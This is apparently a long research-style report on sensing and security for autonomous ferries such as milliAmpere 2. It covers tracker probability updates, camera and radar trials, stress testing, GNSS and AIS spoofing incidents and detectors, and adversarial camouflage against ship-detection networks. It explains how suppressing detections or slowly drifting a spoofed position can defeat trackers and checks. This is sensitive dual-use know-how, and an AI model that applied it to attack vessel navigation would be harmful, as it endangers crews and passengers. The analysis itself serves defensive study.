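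For each detection in the gate, the tracker calculates the probability that it came from this boat, along with the probability that none of them did. If it predicts the boat at 50 metres and receives detections at 49 and 55 metres, it might assign them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, which leaves 0.1 for neither. The weighted difference from the prediction is then 0.7 × (−1) + 0.2 × 5, or +0.3 metre. A Kalman filter, the standard method for combining a prediction with a measurement, moves the estimate by a fraction of that distance. The fraction depends on how uncertain the prediction and the detections are.

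When several boats are close together, calculating each track separately may assign one detection to two tracks. The joint version, JIPDA, considers all the tracks at once, so each object can account for at most one detection and each detection can belong to at most one object, as *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019) explains for people on foot. NTNU's studies of multi-sensor fusion used variants of JIPDA.

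On milliAmpere 2, a detection that fits no existing track starts a new preliminary track with an existence probability of 0.2. The tracker confirms the track when this probability rises above 0.9, and only confirmed tracks go to the collision-avoidance software. The tracker deletes a track when its existence probability falls below 0.1 or its position becomes too uncertain.

### How missed detections remove a boat

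Let *r* be the existence probability before a scan and *P* the probability, set by the engineers, that the sensor detects a real object in one scan. If the sensor detects nothing, there are two possible explanations. The boat is there and the sensor missed it, which has probability *r*(1 − *P*), or there is no boat, which has probability 1 − *r*. Bayes' rule gives the new existence probability as the first of these divided by their sum:

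$$r'=\frac{r(1-P)}{r(1-P)+(1-r)}=\frac{r(1-P)}{1-rP}$$

This version leaves out some details, such as false detections inside the gate and boats that leave the area between scans. The table shows its effect on a track that starts at 0.90, for three illustrative values of *P*.

| Consecutive scans without a detection | *P* = 0.5 | *P* = 0.7 | *P* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
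| 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Two missed detections bring the track below the deletion threshold of 0.1 when *P* = 0.9, compared with seven when *P* = 0.5. The calculation treats each miss as evidence that the boat is absent, and gives that evidence more weight the more reliable the engineers assume the camera to be. This is sensible when misses are random. In a suppression attack, however, the tracker will drop a hidden boat faster if the detector performed well in ordinary sea trials, because the engineers will have given it a high value of *P*.

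New tracks are even more fragile. A preliminary track at 0.2 falls to 0.02 after one miss if *P* = 0.9, and the tracker deletes it. An attacker may therefore not need to hide a boat in every image, because interrupting the detections often enough could keep the track from being confirmed.

A radar detection can counteract the camera misses. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that the boat exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. An existence probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. Each miss multiplies the odds by 1 − *P*, so two misses with *P* = 0.9 reduce them to 0.09. If a radar detection at the predicted position is 20 times as likely with a boat there as without one, it raises the odds to 1.8 and the existence probability to 0.64. With *P* = 0.5 for the camera, the same two misses and one radar detection give an existence probability of 0.98.

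With a deletion threshold, the order of detections and misses also matters. The track survives at 0.64 if the radar detection arrives between the two misses. If it arrives after both, the tracker has already deleted the track, and the detection can only start a new one at 0.2.

Update rates cause a further problem. milliAmpere 2's cameras each take five images a second. Suppose the radar sweeps once a second and detects the boat every time, and that each detection again multiplies the odds by 20. If the detector misses the boat in every image, the odds shrink by a factor of 32 between sweeps, even with *P* = 0.5. The track falls just below 0.1 in the third second, and the tracker deletes it even though the radar has detected the boat on every sweep. The formula treats the five images as independent evidence, although they show the same boat in the same light. An adversarial patch that works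 in one image will probably work in the next.

Runs of misses also occur without an attacker. *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026) covers boats that radar can detect but that are near or beyond the lidar's maximum range. Many lidar scans without a detection arrive between radar updates, which can cause the tracker to drop the boat. Its tracker therefore varies the lidar's detection probability with range. It also decides whether to keep a track by counting detections over recent scans, and it had to count over as many as 30 scans to keep tracks that depended on radar at medium range. Varying the detection probability with range solves the problem for boats that are too far away, but it would not help against an attacker who suppressed detections at 40 metres, where the system treats the camera as reliable.

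Another remedy is to estimate visibility separately from existence, as the tracker in *Sensor Combinations in Heterogeneous Multi-sensor Fusion for Maritime Target Tracking* does. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a boat has a 20 per cent chance of being invisible to the camera for the whole encounter, and that the camera otherwise detects it with *P* = 0.9. Two misses then lower the existence probability from 0.90 to 0.65 instead of 0.08. Further misses lower it no further than 0.64, because a boat the camera cannot see would produce the same misses as no boat at all. However, false tracks also last longer. If the boat is a kayak that radar and lidar also miss, no other sensor can confirm it.

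All these calculations depend on realistic detection rates. According to an NTNU project notice for the Trondheim ferry, using the tracker requires a thorough understanding of how often each sensor detects real objects and reports false ones. The notice proposes estimating these rates separately for different parts of the canal, and notes a lack of standardized tools for checking whether the chosen values are valid. Such estimates can improve the tracker in ordinary traffic, but they can't predict how often a camera will miss a boat that someone is trying to hide. The idea of using disagreement between sensors as a security measure came later.

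### Cameras compared with radar and lidar

The georeferencing study compared cameras with radar off DNV GL's headquarters outside Oslo. The cameras stood on land, 3 metres above sea level, and recorded by day and by night in calm water. The targets were a small aluminium boat and a kayak with a radar reflector, 100 to 400 metres away. Both carried phones that logged their GPS positions.

| Sensor | Time to establish a track (daytime only) | Time without a track | Track interruptions | False tracks | Time more than 15 m off |
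|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 15.0 s | 393 s | 28 | 20 | 18 s |
| Daylight camera | 41.9 s (1.4 s) | 123 s | 170 | 87 | 103 s |
| Infrared camera | 5.1 s (3.2 s) | 307 s | 341 | 113 | 197 s |
| Both cameras | 4.5 s (0.6 s) | 274 s | 450 | 223 | 212 s |

By day, the cameras established tracks much faster than the radar. They lost the boats far more often than the radar did, but for shorter periods, and left them untracked for less time overall. Helgesen and colleagues conclude that the cameras reduced track breaks, but this is true only of the breaks' total duration.

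The radar produced fewer false tracks and usually gave more accurate positions. The daylight camera's false tracks may have come partly from seabirds, which the detector tended to report as boats. Some tracks counted as false were real boats without a GPS logger, so the figures overstate the errors for every sensor. Combining the two cameras started tracks faster than using either alone, but it also produced more false tracks and more interruptions. The researchers suggest these problems arose because they had not tuned the tracker for several sensors.

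These results are from fixed cameras on land, and a reflector makes a kayak much easier than usual for radar to detect. Later tests used data recorded aboard milliAmpere. The daylight cameras' detection performance was above 0.75, about the same as the lidar's, and their maximum range was longer. In an area of the Trondheimsfjord with no moored boats, adding camera bearings to lidar data made tracks more accurate and shortened the periods without a track. Helgesen, Stahl and Brekke (2023), in *Maritime Tracking with Georeferenced Multi-Camera Fusion*, then found that a camera pipeline with position estimates outperformed a lidar benchmark on several detection and tracking measures.

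Autoferry's *Maritime Sensor Fusion Benchmark Dataset* contains nine scenarios recorded from milliAmpere on two partly cloudy days in May 2021. They show which ordinary difficulties the project was concerned with. In one, the leisure boat Havfruen overtakes the research ship Gunnerus at speed while hidden behind it. In another, two boats travel side by side, close enough for the radar to merge them. The three reference vessels, whose positions are known, are a leisure boat, a research ship and a professional jet boat. None is a kayak.

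Helgesen's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Sensor Tracking for Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, explains another limit of recorded data. If the tracker detects a boat and the vessel stops, the sensors record a different scene than if the vessel had continued. Researchers can replay stored data through a new tracker, but they need a simulator or a trial on the water to see what happens after the vessel reacts.

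### A crossing with cameras alone

In December 2022 Helgesen and colleagues tested the complete loop on milliAmpere 2. They replaced radar and lidar with the eight cameras and kept the IPDA tracker and its thresholds from the earlier public trial. To their knowledge, this was the first purely camera-based maritime collision-avoidance system in the scientific literature.

The ferry followed a fixed path across the canal and avoided other boats by changing speed or stopping. For each confirmed track, the planner drew a zone around the other boat that the ferry must not enter, and two outer zones that it could enter with a penalty. The planner assumed that the other boat would keep its course and speed, and calculated when these zones would cover each part of the ferry's path. It then searched for the sequence of speeds with the lowest total penalty that avoided the forbidden zone, and planned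 again if new tracking data showed a conflict.

The ferry made six crossings in poor winter light, with snow and thick cloud. On each, it would have hit a six-metre aluminium leisure boat, either moving or stationary, if it had not reacted. It avoided the boat every time. On the first crossing, the ferry stopped when the boat was about 20 metres away and waited 15 seconds for it to pass. On the fifth, the boat made a U-turn, which broke the tracker's assumption of constant velocity, and crossed the ferry's path again. The ferry stopped a second time.

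Two small accidental failures resembled the outcomes of an attack. On the second crossing, the tracker briefly lost the boat the ferry was waiting for, but the ferry stayed where it was until the track returned. Shortly before docking, a false track made the ferry stop again briefly.

A more serious problem was that network overload kept about 40 per cent of the images from reaching the software. Runs of missing detections ended some preliminary tracks soon after they started, as the formula for missed detections would predict. On the third crossing, the boat came out from under a dark bridge less than 50 metres away, and the ferry set off anyway. According to the researchers, the ferry would very probably have waited if it had had a confirmed track. It still stopped about 20 metres from the boat.

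The ferry's low speed gave it time to recover from late tracks. At 3 knots it covers about 1.5 metres a second, so it travels three metres if a track arrives two seconds late. At 20 knots it would travel more than 20 metres. The trial shows that cameras could steer a slow ferry around one cooperative boat in a narrow canal. It provides little evidence about several boats at once, higher speeds or open water, where the range errors of a low camera become much larger. The researchers' list of improvements included higher cameras, compliance with COLREG and fusion with lidar and radar.

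### Searching for failures in simulation

Six crossings are too few to reveal rare failures, so NTNU students and researchers also looked for them in simulators. They used adaptive stress testing, a method that others had developed to test collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. A learning algorithm changes the simulated surroundings step by step and uses the system's responses to gradually concentrate on changes that bring it closer to failure. The aim is to find the most likely way for the system to fail.

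Lytskjold and Mengshoel (2023), in *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to milliAmpere 2 and gave the algorithm this score to maximise:

$$f=\prod_t P(x_t\mid s_t)+\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if there is a collision}\\ -d & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the disturbance applied at time *t*, such as a change of course by another boat, and *s* is the state of the simulation at that time. The product is the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances. *R*<sub>E</sub> is a fixed reward for a collision, and *d* is the closest distance between the ferry and another boat. A near miss therefore scores higher than a pass at a greater distance, and a collision caused by ordinary behaviour scores higher than one that needs an improbable series of manoeuvres.

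The NTNU master's thesis *Adaptive Stress Testing applied to a Maritime Object Detection System* (2022) used the method on a lidar detector for an autonomous vessel. The simulator, built in the Unity game engine, traced laser beams to the ships and back, and a clustering algorithm grouped the returns. The search algorithm chose each ship's destination, and the ships found their own way there around obstacles. Any mismatch between the number of clusters and the number of objects counted as a failure, which could happen when the detector missed a ship, merged two ships into one cluster or split one ship into several.

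*Adaptive Stress Testing of Situational Awareness for an Autonomous Passenger Ferry*, a thesis involving the NTNU spin-off Zeabuz, reports that the search found several such failures in three case studies, all of kinds already known. The detector may still have other weaknesses, because the search is not exhaustive and returns only the most likely failure. According to the thesis, the tracker downstream handles the failures found, but the detector and tracker should be tested together. The thesis reports promising results but leaves open how well the method finds failures that nobody has foreseen.

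Other studies tested the collision-avoidance software. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, let a search algorithm steer one or more boats around a simulated milliAmpere 2 and add noise to the positions that the planner received. At first, most of the collisions it found were boats ramming the stationary ferry. The researchers then counted only collisions in which the ferry was moving, and about 8 to 9 per cent of the simulations ended in one. The algorithm was looking for collisions and controlled the other boats, so this figure is not an accident rate. The tests also used an earlier version of the ferry's navigation system.

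This kind of search uses a method similar to an attack's, but its score favours likely events. An adversarial patch that makes a boat disappear from every image would almost never occur in normal traffic, so even if the simulator could produce one, the product of probabilities would lower its score. To look for attacks, testers would have to replace that product with limits on what an attacker can change, such as the size of a printed pattern or the signals a transmitter can send.

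## False positions and false ships, 2013 to 2026

The software on the Trondheim ferries uses the vessel's satellite position to distinguish boats from land, and an attacker with a radio transmitter can falsify that position. Researchers demonstrated this on a yacht in 2013, and by 2026 interference with satellite navigation affected hundreds of ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf. It is much less certain how far this interference has caused particular accidents.

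### Why receivers accept false signals

A GNSS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its location and the time of sending, and the delay gives the distance. The receiver's own clock is inexact, so the distance it measures to satellite *i* is

$$\rho_i=\|s_i-x\|+c\,b$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the satellite's position, *x* the receiver's position, *b* the clock error and *c* the speed of light. Four satellites give four equations, enough to solve for three coordinates and the clock error. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so counterfeit signals that change the apparent arrival times by fractions of a microsecond can move the computed position by tens or hundreds of metres. If the false times are consistent with one another, a wrong position satisfies all the equations.

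Civil GNSS signals are unencrypted and unauthenticated, as Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, so a receiver cannot check who sent them. Their format is public and their data are highly predictable, whereas military GPS signals are designed to be unpredictable. Real signals are very faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres, so a nearby transmitter needs little power to drown them out or replace them.

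AIS messages have a public format too, and a ship that receives one has no built-in way to verify the identity or position in it. A false AIS contact comes either from a ship with a spoofed GNSS receiver, which broadcasts its false position without the crew knowing, or from someone broadcasting messages for a ship that is elsewhere or does not exist.

### A yacht drawn off course

In June 2013 Bhatti, Humphreys and their colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin took over the navigation of the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, with its captain's cooperation. According to UT Austin, the yacht was about 30 miles off Italy, and the team used a briefcase-sized device on its upper deck. The device's counterfeit signals gradually overpowered the real ones at the yacht's two GPS antennas, and no alarm sounded.

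The false signals first made the yacht appear to drift sideways at 0.5 metres a second, as if in an ocean current. The captain steered the other way to bring the displayed position back to the planned line, which took the yacht itself off the line. At that rate, an error of 200 metres builds up in just under seven minutes. The researchers then raised the drift to 2 metres a second until the yacht was 700 metres off the line, and held the error constant so that the yacht sailed parallel to it. The displayed position stayed within 200 metres of the line throughout.

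Afterwards they ran the recorded data through a program that compared GNSS with dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using heading and speed. Its test statistic was

$$q=\nu^{T}S^{-1}\nu$$

where ν is the difference between the measured and predicted values, and *S* describes how large such differences normally are. The program raises an alarm when *q* exceeds a threshold. Wind and currents also cause differences, and the longer the program waits between checks, the larger the ordinary ones become. If it checks too often, the false drift since the last check is too small to stand out. If it checks too rarely, the attacker may have finished before the next check.

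For a safe corridor of 200 metres either side of the line, the best interval was about 250 seconds. Even then, the worst-case attack had a probability of about 0.90 of pushing the yacht out of the corridor undetected. With a limit of 3 kilometres and one false alarm a month, the probability was still 0.67, and it came close to zero only at about 7 kilometres. The program missed the slow stage of the real attack and detected the fast stage in four of five runs, which differed only in when the checks began.

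The experiment is strong evidence because it took place on the water and moved a real ship. But the transmitter was aboard, with a clear path to the antennas, so the trial is weak evidence of how easily someone could do the same from another boat. The yacht's speed log was also out of order, so the program had to assume a speed of 15 knots. An autonomous vessel would probably respond as the captain did, because a track-keeping controller steers to bring the GNSS position back to the planned line.

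In 2014 Mark Psiaki and Brady O'Hanlon of Cornell University spent a week on the same yacht testing a spoofing detector, Sail-World reported. Bhatti and Humphreys consider a two-antenna technique especially promising for ships. Real satellite signals arrive from many directions, while a single spoofer's signals all arrive from one, and a pair of antennas can measure the difference. Because the technique examines the signals, it does not depend on how fast the false position drifts.

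### From the Black Sea to fabricated warships

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote up the experiment, they knew of no confirmed malicious attack of this kind. In June 2017 the US Maritime Administration issued an alert about GPS interference in the Black Sea, after receivers on ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk placed them at an airport. The agency called the report unconfirmed, but the symptoms fit spoofing, since a jammed receiver would normally have lost its position. The research organisation C4ADS later documented thousands of suspected spoofing incidents involving civilian vessels. Dagdilelis cites these incidents as a reason for his work on the GreenHopper project.

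In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both moored in Odesa, USNI News reported. Anyone can produce such a track by sending false messages to a tracking website over the internet, but nearby ships do not receive them. To reach an autonomous vessel's own AIS receiver, an attacker has to transmit by radio within its range.

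A fabricated ship should have no radar echo. Within radar range, a missing echo is good evidence that a reported container ship is fake, but weak evidence that a small plastic boat is, because radar might miss a real one. Researchers have since tested a sensor-fusion system against false AIS and radar contacts.

### What investigators have established

The passenger ferry *Marco Polo* ran aground off southern Sweden on 22 October 2023 after a GPS receiver failed without any interference. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's report *MARCO POLO* (2025) shows how long a false position can go unnoticed. At 02:00 local time the receiver's date jumped back to March 2004, the electronic chart and radars rejected its signal, and the chart display switched to dead reckoning. The crew acknowledged the alarms but did nothing more, and the third officer thought the problem affected only one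 radar.

The chart display corrected for a drift of two degrees to starboard, but the ferry was drifting two to three degrees to port. Three hours later the ferry passed the wrong side of an island and struck a shoal at 17 knots. It continued and ran hard aground eleven minutes later. An hour after that, the chart display still showed the ferry in water 30 metres deep, so the master reported that depth to the rescue centre.

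The correct information was available throughout. The radar showed the ferry passing between the island and the mainland. The AIS transponder used a second GPS receiver, which worked normally, and the rescue centre could see from the AIS track that the ferry was aground. The Authority attributed the accident to inadequate procedures after the loss of the GPS signal and to the crew's reliance on one method of navigation. Software that compared the two receivers' positions would have detected this fault, but it might not detect spoofing, which can affect both receivers in the same way.

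Investigators outside the company have only suspected the cause of the container ship *MSC Antonia*'s grounding near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Schuler (2025) reported in *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* that Windward, a maritime data company, thought GPS spoofing was the likely cause. Two days later, Schuler (2025) reported in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* that Pole Star, another tracking company, had reviewed the ship's AIS data and concluded that GPS interference was the cause. The data contained large jumps in position, including one to a point about 80 kilometres inland (Maritime Risk International, *Spoofing grounding*, 2025).

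The jumps are convincing evidence of interference, but "confirms" is too strong. AIS data show the position the ship broadcast, not what the officers were steering by or whether they had noticed the fault. A jump of 80 kilometres is hard to miss, but a smaller error could have misled them, or they could have known that GPS was unreliable and made a mistake navigating without it. According to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, MSC itself had not confirmed spoofing as the cause.

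The evidence is weaker still for the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, which collided and caught fire in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025. The *Front Eagle* was heading south at 13.1 knots when it turned to starboard and struck the slower *Adalynn* near the stern, according to an analysis reported by gCaptain. UKMTO, the British office that collects security reports from merchant ships, had warned the day before of an increase in interference in the region, and Lloyd's List reported that the *Front Eagle*'s AIS had suffered some interference.

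The *Front Eagle*'s owner called the collision a navigational incident. *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (Marine Link, 2025) reports that the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates, citing preliminary information, blamed a misjudgement by one of the vessels and drew no link to interference. UKMTO found no indication of hostile activity (Shipping Australia, 2025). Interference could still have contributed, for example by misleading a crew about how close the ships would pass. But radar measures another ship's position relative to the hull without GNSS, so a false position is a less obvious explanation for a collision than for a grounding.

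### The scale of interference in 2026

Interference rises and falls with conflicts. UKMTO (2025) reported that it had eased in the Red Sea, including around Jeddah, by November 2025, but also complained that ships reported it inconsistently. According to Windward figures cited in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026), interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships within a day of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 1,735 events on 655 vessels by 3 March, most lasting three to four hours.

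Another data company, Starboard Maritime Intelligence, reached a similar figure of at least 1,000 ships, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*. Starboard's analysts thought several coastal states might be responsible. Armed forces use jamming and spoofing against drones and guided weapons, and nearby merchant ships receive the same signals.

An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day "in the Strait of Hormuz were jammed" in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). That figure probably covers a wider area and counts the same waiting ships day after day. It cannot be the number of ships passing through the strait, because UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) counts 1,450 complete transits between 28 February and 6 August, or about nine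 a day. UKMTO's count comes from AIS, so it misses ships that switched off their transponders, but hardly enough of them to explain the difference.

Ships have also reported interference far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes reports from seven ships approaching Long Beach on the night of 29 January 2026. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency now advises shipping companies and ports to work out how they would operate without GPS. A crewed ship can still use charts and have people take bearings, but a vessel with nobody aboard needs software to do this.

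### What a false position does aboard

Suppose an autonomous ferry is following a planned line north along the middle of a channel 300 metres wide, and a spoofer slowly shifts its GNSS position 200 metres to the east. The controller steers west to compensate. The chart still shows the ferry on its planned line, but it is really 200 metres west of the line and 50 metres outside the channel.

A charted buoy lies 1,000 metres due north of the ferry's true position, and the false position is 200 metres east of the true one. The radar measures the buoy's range and bearing correctly, but the software adds them to the false position and plots the echo 200 metres east of the buoy on the chart. From the false position, the buoy should appear about 11 degrees to the left (arctan(200/1,000) = 11.3 degrees), but the camera shows it dead ahead.

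Another ship is 800 metres north and 300 metres east of the ferry, and broadcasts its true position by AIS. Relative to the ferry's false position, the AIS contact appears 100 metres to the east, while the radar contact remains 300 metres to the east. A tracker with a narrow gate will treat them as two ships, and the planner may slow the ferry for the one that seems closer to its path. With a wide gate, the tracker may combine them into one ship at a false position between the two.

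| Comparison | Result in the example | Does it reveal the false position? |
|---|---|---|
| First GNSS receiver with second | Both give the same false position | No |
| Radar with lidar or camera, for a nearby boat | All agree, because they measure from the hull | No |
| Radar with chart, for the buoy ahead | Echo 200 m east of the charted buoy | Yes |
| Camera bearing with chart, for the buoy ahead | Bearing differs by 11 degrees | Yes, if the heading is right |
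| Camera bearing with chart, for a buoy due east | No difference in bearing | No |
| Radar with AIS, for a ship sending its true position | Contacts 200 m apart | Yes, but either ship's position could be wrong |
| Radar with AIS, for a ship with the same 200 m error | Contacts coincide | No |
| GNSS with dead reckoning, after a sudden jump | Position 200 m from the prediction | Yes |
| GNSS with dead reckoning, during a drift of 0.5 m/s | Looks like a current of about one knot | Probably not |

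Adding cameras, lidars or radars therefore does not by itself protect a vessel from a false position. They can all give the same position for a kayak relative to the ferry while the ferry is in the wrong part of the harbour. The software has to compare their measurements with a fixed reference, such as a chart, or with other ships' positions. If the AIS contacts of five ships are all displaced from their radar echoes by the same distance in the same direction, the ferry's own position is almost certainly wrong. A single displaced contact probably means the fault is with that ship.

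Comparing radar echoes with the chart would reveal the eastward error if the shore ran straight from north to south, but a straight east-west shore would look the same from the true and false positions. Bhatti and Humphreys add that tides, coarse charts and measurement errors often put radar echoes out of line with charts even in normal conditions, so many crews do not trust the comparison.

While the error is growing, it also creates false motion. A boat at anchor appears to move at 0.5 metres a second, and echoes from land slide across the chart and out of the area the land filter covers. The ferry's own AIS transponder broadcasts the false position to everyone else.

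The ferry can still use radar, lidar and cameras alone to avoid other boats, since a collision depends on relative positions. Rocks and shallows are a greater danger because none of these sensors can detect them under water, and the ferry relies on its position on the chart to avoid them.

Heading measurements can fail too. A satellite compass like milliAmpere's calculates heading from GNSS signals at two or more antennas. A heading error of one degree shifts the plotted position of a radar contact at a range of one kilometre by 17 metres. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) describes a test in which electromagnetic interference with a ship's heading sensor made the radar picture jitter and turn wildly, although nothing was wrong with the radar itself.

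### Finding the position without satellites

The Danish project behind the GreenHopper also produced a way of checking GNSS against radar and the chart, which Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection*, tested on data recorded in the South Funen Archipelago. The method first looks for the position and heading at which the radar picture best fits the charted shoreline. In simplified form, it scores each radar echo *z* from the shore, for a candidate position and heading *x*, as

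$$L(z\mid x)=a\,e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}+b$$

*D* is the distance from the plotted echo to the nearest charted shore, σ is the typical size of that distance, and *a* and *b* are constants. The score falls as the echo moves away from the shore, but never below *b*, so a few stray echoes from boats cannot rule out the right position. The program multiplies the scores of all the echoes and searches for the candidate with the highest product.

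With this rough position, the program can match stationary radar contacts to the buoys on the chart. It then calculates a more accurate position and heading from the distances and bearings of two buoys, much as navigators have long done by hand. This is less reliable when the buoys are close together, and the program can wrongly match an anchored ship to a buoy.

The error, measured against GNSS, had a standard deviation of 61 metres with the shoreline and 21 metres with buoys. Buoys with radar reflectors were not always in range, so the spoofing detector used only the shoreline. In the ferry example, the 200-metre offset is a little over three times the typical shoreline error. A single measurement might therefore look suspicious, but the error varies with the shape of the coast and the age of the chart, so a fixed alarm threshold would cause false alarms.

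The detector looks instead for a change in the distance between the GNSS and radar positions. It compares a 9-minute window of data with an 18-minute reference window, leaving a gap of 10 minutes between them, and calculates

$$g=\sum_{r\in M}\log\frac{\hat p_M(r)}{\hat p_L(r)}$$

Here *r* is each distance in the test window *M*, and the two probabilities come from distributions fitted to *M* and to the reference window *L*. If nothing has changed, the distributions are similar and *g* stays small. The researchers set the alarm threshold to allow an average of one false alarm a year.

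They then added a simulated sideways drift of 20 metres a minute to the recorded GNSS positions. In the example they describe in detail, a detector that assumed a normal distribution raised the alarm after 9 minutes, when the error had reached 180 metres. A detector that estimated the shape of the distribution from the data raised it after 5.8 minutes, at 116 metres. Running both together combines their strengths. A jammed receiver that keeps repeating its last position is easier to detect, because the error grows as fast as the vessel moves, which at 6 knots is about 185 metres a minute.

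These results are better than dead reckoning achieved on the yacht, because radar can distinguish a current, which moves the vessel itself, from a spoofer, which moves only the GNSS position. But the researchers tuned the detectors on 1,000 simulated attacks on the same recorded voyage, so detection may take longer elsewhere. They also reported only one rate of drift. An attacker could use a much slower one, which would enter the reference window and begin to look normal. Nobody was steering by the false position, so the test shows that the detector can raise an alarm, but not what a vessel should do next. A position with a typical error of 61 metres may be accurate enough to stay in open water, but a ferry cannot dock with it.

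Inertial navigation can bridge a short gap. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the vessel's motion without any outside signal, so a radio transmitter cannot spoof them, but their errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error *e* produces a position error of ½*et*² after time *t*. An error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. A slow drift in the reported position is therefore much harder to detect with inertial sensors than a sudden jump.

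Cameras could provide a more accurate check close to shore. Bearings to two charted objects give two lines on the chart, and the vessel is where they cross. At 500 metres, a bearing error of half a degree moves a line by about 4 metres, although the crossing point becomes uncertain if the lines are nearly parallel. If the heading also comes from GNSS, the software needs a third object to calculate that too. Dagdilelis and colleagues mention cameras as an alternative to satellite positioning, but tested only radar. The camera check also requires a neural detector that recognises the right buoy or lighthouse in the image, and an attacker who can deceive that detector could interfere with the check.

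## Attacks on ship-detection networks, 2019 to 2025

In 2019 researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) used computed patterns to make a neural network misclassify pictures of frigates as civilian ships. In later studies, researchers made detectors report ships that did not exist, and corrupted a detector through its training images. All these experiments used stored images. The patterns and perturbations worked much better against the networks used to compute them than against others.

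### Camouflage for warships

During both world wars, navies painted some ships in dazzle camouflage, bold patterns that made it harder for an observer to judge a ship's course, speed and distance. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) wanted to know whether a pattern could similarly confuse image-recognition software. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019) trained one network to tell military vessels from civilian ones, and a second to generate patterns that would make the first one fail. The second network lays a pattern over part of a frigate in an image, the classifier returns its confidence that the ship is military, and training adjusts the generator to lower that confidence. The resulting patterns were very effective against that classifier.

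The camouflage changed the single label that a classifier gives to a whole picture. A ferry's detector also has to find each object. If it mislabelled a frigate as a cruise ship, the ferry would still register a large obstacle and would normally have the same duties towards it under COLREG. The error matters more for a military system that has to decide whether to let a ship pass or raise an alarm.

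In *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Brattli and colleagues (2020) degraded adversarial camouflage patterns in various ways. The more they degraded the patterns, the less often the patterns fooled the classifier. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) reported that the patterns withstood noise and clutter better than a loss of contrast or resolution. Sensitivity to those losses is a serious weakness at sea, where haze lowers contrast and distance lowers resolution. But the team trained new generators on degraded pictures, and the first results suggested that this makes the patterns more robust.

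The later of the two 2020 papers tested how much the attack depends on knowing the classifier. The researchers trained seven ResNet classifiers with 18 to 101 layers, three on 93,000 photographs of military and civilian ships from a ship-spotting website and four on a smaller set of 1,800 frigates and 1,800 cruise ships. Each made at most three errors on 191 unaltered test pictures. To imitate paint, the researchers blurred the edges of the pattern and made it 90 per cent opaque. As a control, they covered the same area with a checkerboard or part of a cruise ship. The classifiers still confidently identified the ship as military, so covering part of the hull was evidently not enough to cause an error.

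One pattern, computed against an 18-layer classifier trained on the smaller set, fooled that classifier on five of six test frigates. It fooled a 34-layer classifier trained on the same set on one of six, and it never fooled the three classifiers trained on the larger set. A pattern computed against the 18-layer classifier trained on the larger set fooled the 18-layer classifier trained on the smaller set on one of six frigates. Løkken and colleagues call the transfer results somewhat inconclusive, and six pictures are too few to show how well the patterns transfer. An attack that worked 40% of the time would still fail on all six about 5% of the time.

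They also trained a generator against four classifiers at once, aiming to reduce each one's confidence in the label "military" to below 25 per cent. Each classifier then labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian and at least one as military. Since the test used the same four classifiers as the training, it shows only that one pattern can weaken several known networks. It still suggests that running several networks side by side gives little protection if the attacker has copies of all of them.

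In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) studied patches meant to hide planes and vessels from detectors that analyse drone footage, since these targets are too large to hide under nets. Success in one view is weak evidence of success in the other when comparing drones with ferries, because a drone films the deck from above and a ferry's camera films the hull from the side, against water or a quay.

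### Attacks that transfer between detectors

In a black-box attack on a ferry, the attacker could train a substitute detector on public pictures of ships. Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, measured how well this works for ship detectors. TOG stands for "targeted objectness gradient", where objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object, whatever its class. One version of the attack hides objects, another creates false contacts and others change the labels of detected objects. Every attack in this study aimed to create false contacts, so the results do not directly measure the risk that an attack hides a real boat.

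The researchers used large and small versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, relatives of the YOLOv4 detector on milliAmpere 2. They trained them on three public datasets:

- ABOships-PLUS has 9,880 images filmed from a sightseeing boat, mostly of small and medium-sized objects.
- SeaShips has 31,455 images, mostly of large ships.
- SMD-Plus, a corrected version of the Singapore Maritime Dataset, has objects of all sizes.

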